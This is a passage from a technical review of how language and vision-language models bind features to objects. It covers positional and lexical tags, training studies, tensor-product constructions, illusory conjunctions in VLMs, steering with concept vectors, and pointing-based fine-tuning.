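- *Pie* means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself. This is the *reflexive* mechanism.

The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position. The other two mechanisms compensated where position was less reliable, and which of them mattered more depended on where the answer stood within its group.

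A transformer needs the reflexive mechanism because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for *tea* can include information about Tim, but the vector for *Tim* cannot include information about tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", searching the names for information about tea will fail, so the model has to find a pointer to *Tim* and then follow it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula, with a bell curve centred on the position for the positional mechanism and a single spike for each of the other two. For Gemma-2-2b, the formula's predictions of the model's answers after such edits had an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual distribution, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. Keeping all three mechanisms but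 replacing the bell curve with a spike scored 0.85.

A simple scheme shows how ordered tags could produce a bell curve. If the key for the kth group is (k, −k²/2) and the query for group q is (q, 1), their dot product is qk − k²/2, which is highest when k equals q. Taking the exponential gives weights that fall off in a bell curve around q. With seven groups, the right one gets 40% of the weight in the middle and 57% at either end, where it has neighbours on only one side. With orthogonal keys of equal length, all the wrong groups would get the same weight and the ends would have no advantage. The errors that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed look much more like those of ordered keys.

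The lexical mechanism is sharper, probably because names differ in more ways than neighbouring places in a list do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that the vectors attention compares have separate subspaces for order and word identity, and that the word-identity subspace has more dimensions. The vectors for names need not be orthogonal for retrieval to be sharp, since the exponential in the softmax can turn a modest difference in scores into a clear choice.

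Longer texts weaken both kinds of cue. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups. In Gemma-2-2b, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism had less effect. They suggest this may be one reason language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### How binding develops in training

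Pretrained models already have these mechanisms, so studying how they arise requires training a network from scratch. Wu and colleagues did this with the transformer described earlier, which learned to follow chains of variable assignments. It had 37.8 million parameters and read 17-line programs with chains of up to four steps. Early in training, it guessed from the first two lines, and this shortcut was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was in the first line.

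The trained network made almost no errors, but it still used this shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, an early layer moved the number straight to the end of the program. In other programs, successive layers moved the number from line to line. One attention head moved it in both the second and third steps of the chain, so the network had learned a reusable operation.

At the end of each line, the network kept the number and the variable's name in different parts of the same vector. Wu and colleagues found ten components that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the number components between two programs changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time. The programs also used ten different digits and 26 different letters, so each symbol could have its own direction. But the components came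 from a principal component analysis, which always produces orthogonal directions, so their separation is partly a product of the method.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked whether tags depend on the network's design or its training data. Each input contained two entity-attribute pairs and a question about one of the entities, all made from arbitrary symbols. When the training data was varied, swapping the tags reversed the answer 100% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when every symbol had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, and it was 23% with a vocabulary of five symbols.

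A plain multilayer network without attention also reached 100%, so tags of this kind do not require attention. However, the plain network received each symbol through its own group of input units, so it too started with separate slots.

A second task tested new bindings. The networks saw three symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete another example with the same pattern. In some versions, each symbol appeared in training only as an A or only as a B, and the test reversed these roles. Transformers with a vocabulary of 100 symbols did well on familiar roles but failed on reversed ones, while those with a much larger vocabulary passed the reversed test. The larger vocabulary may have led to a general rule because a network can learn separate rules for 100 symbols more easily than for thousands. The result agrees with the image experiments in which covering more combinations helped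 more than adding examples.

### Building the mechanism by hand

Tags explain how a model finds a stored fact, but *in-context learning* also requires the model to infer a rule from an example in its prompt and apply it to new material. For instance, the prompt might show "the program was translated by a compiler" rewritten as "translated (a compiler, the program)", followed by "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" for the model to rewrite in the same way.

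In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a transformer that can do this even when the symbols are meaningless. They wrote a symbolic program of simple rules, each of which checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, sets other variables. A compiler translates the program into the weights of a slightly modified transformer, using tensor product representations to encode the program's variables and values as vectors.

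Smolensky and colleagues designed every connection in their network, so they know what each one is for. They also proved that networks of this type can in principle carry out any computation, which answers the old claim that neural networks are unsuited to manipulating symbols. They leave open how trained models perform the same tasks. Their network is most useful as a source of precise hypotheses to test in trained models.

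### Separate, but not orthogonal

The angle between two tags is hard to measure. Feng and Steinhardt could estimate only the differences between tags, because adding the same vector to every tag and subtracting it from every word leaves the model's vectors unchanged. This shift can change the angle between two tags but not the distance between them. For example, the tags (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8.

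The distances between tags therefore provide a better test. Orthogonal tags of equal length are all equally far apart, so none has close neighbours. The order tags in language models appear to have close neighbours, because errors cluster and small edits move an answer to the next item. The models make a discrete final choice between attributes, but they seem to base it on codes that vary continuously and overlap.

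That overlap is a disadvantage when the list is long. Whether it also helps generalisation is unknown, because the tests on pretrained models used common names and objects that had surely filled similar roles in training. Li and Webb withheld roles from training, but they varied the data and not the overlap between tags. Ordered tags might extend beyond the longest list seen in training, since the next tag lies a little further along the same path, whereas a new orthogonal tag would need a direction that the network had never used. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical networks on lists of up to ten pairs, one with ordered tags and one with orthogonal tags, and then test both on lists of twenty.

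## Binding errors in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each, and a language model takes these vectors and the question as input. When a picture contains a red square and a blue circle, the model sometimes reports a blue square. Psychologists call this error an *illusory conjunction* when people make it.

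### Search, counting and description in 2024

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks that psychologists use to study human vision. In the search task, the models had to say whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Similarly, people spot a unique colour equally fast however many objects there are, but they take longer to find a combination of colour and shape with each added object, and make more mistakes if they have to hurry.

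In the counting task, accuracy was very high for up to about five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

The third task was to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

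Showing objects in separate images reduced the errors. When three pairs of objects appeared in one picture, GPT-4V listed all their features correctly 85% of the time, compared with 100% when each pair appeared in a separate picture. The objects were the same in both cases, so the presence of other objects in the picture must have affected accuracy, although separate pictures may also have given the model more detail about each object.

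### How newer models score

The best models no longer fail the search task. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, which is chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. These two models also counted one to four Ts among up to 32 letters with 99.3% and 96.7% accuracy, respectively.

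Claude Opus 4.8 failed one of Wick's tests. Shown only vertical bars, it reported a tilted one in 49 of 100 trials, while GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. But this task requires detecting only a single feature, so the failure is not a binding error. Wick did not test counts above four or descriptions of whole scenes, so these results do not show whether the newest models still make errors on those tasks.

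Most research on the causes of binding errors uses smaller models with public weights, because researchers can inspect their internal vectors. The findings below come from those models and may not apply to the best ones.

### Do the errors imply a compositional code?

Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors are a sign of a compositional code. If every combination had its own unrelated vector, a red L and a green T would have nothing in common with a green L, and a model could not mistake them for one. Models do make this mistake, so they must reuse vectors for *green* and for *L* across combinations.

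A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each object's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and that all the colour and shape vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. A query for a green L then has a dot product of 2 with a green L, 1 with an object that shares one of its features, and 0 with any other object. If attention multiplies these dot products by three before applying the exponential, the green L gets 83% of the attention when there are four distractors that each share one feature with it, but only 29% when there are 49. With 49 distractors that share neither feature, the green L gets 89%.

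A conjunctive code with orthogonal vectors of the same length would give the target 89% in both larger displays, because every distractor would have a dot product of 0 with the query. This would avoid the errors caused by shared features.

Both conjunctive and compositional codes can produce errors, so the evidence for a compositional code is the pattern of errors. If a conjunctive code has more feature combinations than dimensions, their vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and some objects will be confused with others. But these confusions would be no more common between objects that share a feature than between objects that do not. The search and description results therefore support the argument for a compositional code. The counting results do not, because identical objects have identical vectors in both codes unless the code includes location, so both predict that identical objects will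 be hard to count.

A compositional code could avoid binding errors by using a tensor product to bind each object's features to a role for its location. If those roles were orthogonal, the code could reuse the features *green* and *L* at every location and still keep the objects apart. Binding errors suggest that a model reuses features but either lacks sufficiently distinct roles or fails to use them.

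A conjunctive code would avoid binding errors, but as Campbell and colleagues point out, anything a model learned about red triangles would no longer carry over to other red objects. CLIP may already have this limitation, since its mapping from properties to objects seems largely specific to each combination.

### Objects that share a feature have similar vectors

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested directly for a compositional code in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the model 16 objects, one at a time, made by combining four colours with four letters. For each object, they averaged the vectors of the patch containing it over 81 positions, then calculated the similarity of each pair of averages. In an ideal compositional pattern, objects that share one feature are moderately similar, while in an ideal conjunctive pattern each object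 is similar only to itself. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

A perfectly compositional code would also produce the second figure, so this figure does not mean that the code is partly conjunctive. If the compositional pattern assigns a similarity of 1 to identical objects, 0.5 to objects that share one feature and 0 to the rest, it has a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, because both give each object its highest similarity with itself. The evidence is weaker for other models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B.

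The result also suggests that these models do not represent an object purely as a product of its colour and shape. If the colours were orthogonal to one another and the shapes were too, red ⊗ square and red ⊗ circle would have a dot product of zero, as in the conjunctive pattern. The moderate similarity between objects that share a feature would be expected if the models mostly add each object's features.

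Haputhanthri and colleagues then measured attention in scenes with 50 objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention was higher on distractors that shared a feature with the target than on those that shared none, as in the calculation above. They conclude that interference between compositional vectors causes the errors. However, they did not change how much the vectors overlapped, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

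### Steering with concept vectors

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) related overlap to errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They estimated a vector for each colour by averaging the model's vectors for objects of that colour, subtracting the overall average and scaling the result to length 1. They did the same for 36 combinations of colour and shape.

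To test whether the models use these vectors, they edited every patch vector h in a picture. If a is the vector for red and b the vector for blue, the edited version is

h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

The edit removes the red component and adds the same amount of blue. It made Qwen describe a red rose as blue. In 300 edits on photographs, Qwen reported the new colour 85% of the time, InternVL 88% and Gemma 96%, although the vectors came from simple synthetic shapes.

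Replacing one whole object with another was harder. The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unchanged. This worked 78% of the time in Qwen and 75% in Gemma, but only 36% in InternVL.

Vectors from trained linear readouts performed much worse, changing the colour only 3.7% of the time in Qwen and Gemma and replacing whole objects at most 2% of the time in any model. A direction that lets a readout detect a concept may therefore not be one the model itself uses.

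Savietto and colleagues next gave the models a search task using pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes. For each picture, they found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. They then grouped the pictures by this similarity and correlated it with accuracy across the groups. The correlations were between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. As similarity increased, the models more often missed targets that were present and reported ones that were absent.

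The steering experiments show that changing the vectors changes the answers, but not that overlap between the vectors causes the errors, because no experiment changed the overlap. Grouping also removes the variation between individual pictures, which can make a correlation look stronger. A crowded picture is more likely to contain a distractor similar to the target, so some of the effect could come from crowding. Similarity also depended mainly on whether two objects shared a feature, so the search result is largely Campbell and colleagues' finding expressed in terms of vectors.

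A second task separates the vectors from the visible features more clearly. The models chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a given colour. Savietto and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how far the score for its chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. Similarity between concept vectors predicted this confidence better than distance on the colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78–0.84 compared with 0.60–0.66. Different greens, for example, had more similar vectors than their distances on the wheel would suggest.

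They see these results as a case of the trade-off between generalisation and identification described earlier. But the overlap here is between fillers, and a model could have this overlap and still use orthogonal roles for location.

### How much binding information the patches hold

A model could also make binding errors because its image encoder never recorded which features belonged together. Huang and colleagues defined a measure that helps test this. Let O be the list of objects in a scene and Z the encoder's representation. The binding information is

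I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the representation and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. To estimate the second term, they trained a readout for each possible object and added up the readouts' prediction errors. An imperfect readout overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the binding information.

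In the scenes of 18 coloured shapes described at the start, DINOv2-Large's patch vectors left 3.1 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty unresolved, while its summary vector left 20.6. Excluding information about only which colours and shapes were present, the patch vectors held 31.0 of a possible 32.9 bits and the summary vector held 13.9.

The patches probably do better because they separate the objects by location. The readout used attention to weight the patches, and when an object was present, that object's patch almost always got the most weight.

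Some of the binding information in the summary vector also has a reusable structure. Huang and colleagues built a readout that scored a red square as the dot product of a "red" projection and a "square" projection of the vector, using the same "red" projection for every red object. It recovered 15.5 bits, compared with 17.9 for a similar readout with separate weights for each object, so most of this information follows a rule that combines colours with shapes.

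Visual detail also affects binding. In rendered scenes, the share of binding information beyond that from features alone rose from 45% to 59% when the camera was raised so that objects hid less of one another. For CLIP, higher image resolution raised the share from 48% to 56% on coloured shapes. Both tests used the summary vector together with an average of the patches.

If the patches hold nearly all the bindings, the errors may arise later, when the language model processes the patches. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) makes this argument, citing earlier evidence that image encoders contain enough information for tasks on which the full models fail. The figures from Huang and colleagues are consistent with it, but they come from encoders tested outside any vision-language model.

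### Tags for places

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined how the language model processes the image patches. Seven models were given pictures of two objects and a caption to complete, such as "There is an orange triangle and a". The models did this in three stages, each using different attention heads. Heads in the middle layers found the location of the orange triangle. Later heads selected the location of the object not yet mentioned, and the last group used that location to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

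Assouel and colleagues call the code for a location a *position ID*. It corresponds to a role in a tensor product, and the object's features correspond to fillers. But as with the tags in text, the models seem to add the position ID to other vectors instead of multiplying it with them. Kang, Chen and colleagues also report that vision-language models bind "spatial IDs" linearly to the vectors for words.

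Assouel and colleagues tested whether the models rely on these codes, using realistic pictures of two coloured animals. They subtracted the code for one side and added the code for the other, which should make the model report the other animal's colour. This worked more than 79% of the time in all seven models at each of the three stages, although the researchers reported results only for the best settings of edit strength and number of heads. In an earlier version, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) swapped the position codes of two objects' patches in Qwen2-VL-7B, and the reported colour switched 93–99% of the time.

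Assouel and colleagues estimated the codes from the caption task and reused them in a second task, inserting them while the models answered questions such as which colour was directly above a given object. Accuracy improved in all five models that had room to improve. In Qwen models, the codes represented an object's position relative to the other objects more than its absolute position in the picture.

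It is unclear whether the codes are orthogonal. The main test compared them with a pattern in which similarity declines with distance. In a two-by-two grid, orthogonal codes would correlate with that pattern at about 0.95, so a good match cannot distinguish them from overlapping ones.

Position codes also explain some binding errors. The models completed captions for scenes in which every object had distinct features and for scenes in which objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues then averaged the activity of the location-selecting heads across successful trials with distinct features and inserted the average into the trials with shared features.

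| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

This is causal evidence that some errors come from selecting the wrong location. But the edit recovered only between a tenth and a half of the lost accuracy, even though it supplied a clear code for the correct location. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as mistakes in retrieving the features.

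### Training models to bind

Campbell and colleagues predicted that extra training on scenes with several objects would fix binding errors only by making the model's internal representations less compositional, which would harm generalisation. Later results only partly support this prediction.

In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained three small models on questions whose wrong answers differed from the correct one in a single detail, such as "left" instead of "right". On a separate test of spatial relations, LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved from 62.8% to 85.9%, Idefics2-8B from 63.8% to 69.8% and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 57.6% to 60.8%. About two thirds of LLaVA-NeXT's gain also appeared for relation words that had occurred only as wrong answers in training, so the model had not just memorised the correct words. But the improvement carried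 over little to other kinds of question.

Chodavarapu also found that a high score does not always indicate binding. Six models correctly answered 66–95% of questions about parts and wholes when given only a grey image. One such question is how a man and his trousers are related, and a model can guess the answer without the picture.

Haputhanthri and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on search and counting. One version learned to answer immediately, and the other learned to point first, by writing the coordinates, shape and colour of each object in turn. In the search task, both were almost perfect with one target. More targets should have made the task easier, but only the pointing version still did well, apparently because the immediate version had learned a shortcut.

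That failure does not show that its code had become conjunctive. Haputhanthri and colleagues write that the test targets, even in the single-target test, were combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training, so the immediate version seems to have handled some new combinations. They did not report how its object vectors changed.

In the counting task, the models were trained on pictures with up to ten objects and tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, while the immediate version fell to 0%. This comparison is less clear, because the immediate version had never learned to answer with a number above ten, whereas the pointing version could copy the number of the last object on its list. A control suggests that numbering doesn't fully explain the difference, since replacing the coordinates with dots while keeping the numbered descriptions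 gave worse results.

Pointing appears to work by directing attention to one place at a time. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. After Qwen learned to point, it also attended much less to distractors. So the model can read its object vectors one at a time and record each object in separate tokens, which act as slots, even though the vectors still overlap.

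The method is not yet a general solution. On photographs, the pointing version again generalised better to larger counts, but both versions struggled even with the counts they had trained on. Haputhanthri and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write suitable pointing examples for a wide range of tasks. A written search is also not always necessary. In Wick's hardest displays, GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning as the number of letters grew, much as people take longer, but Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens and was just as accurate.
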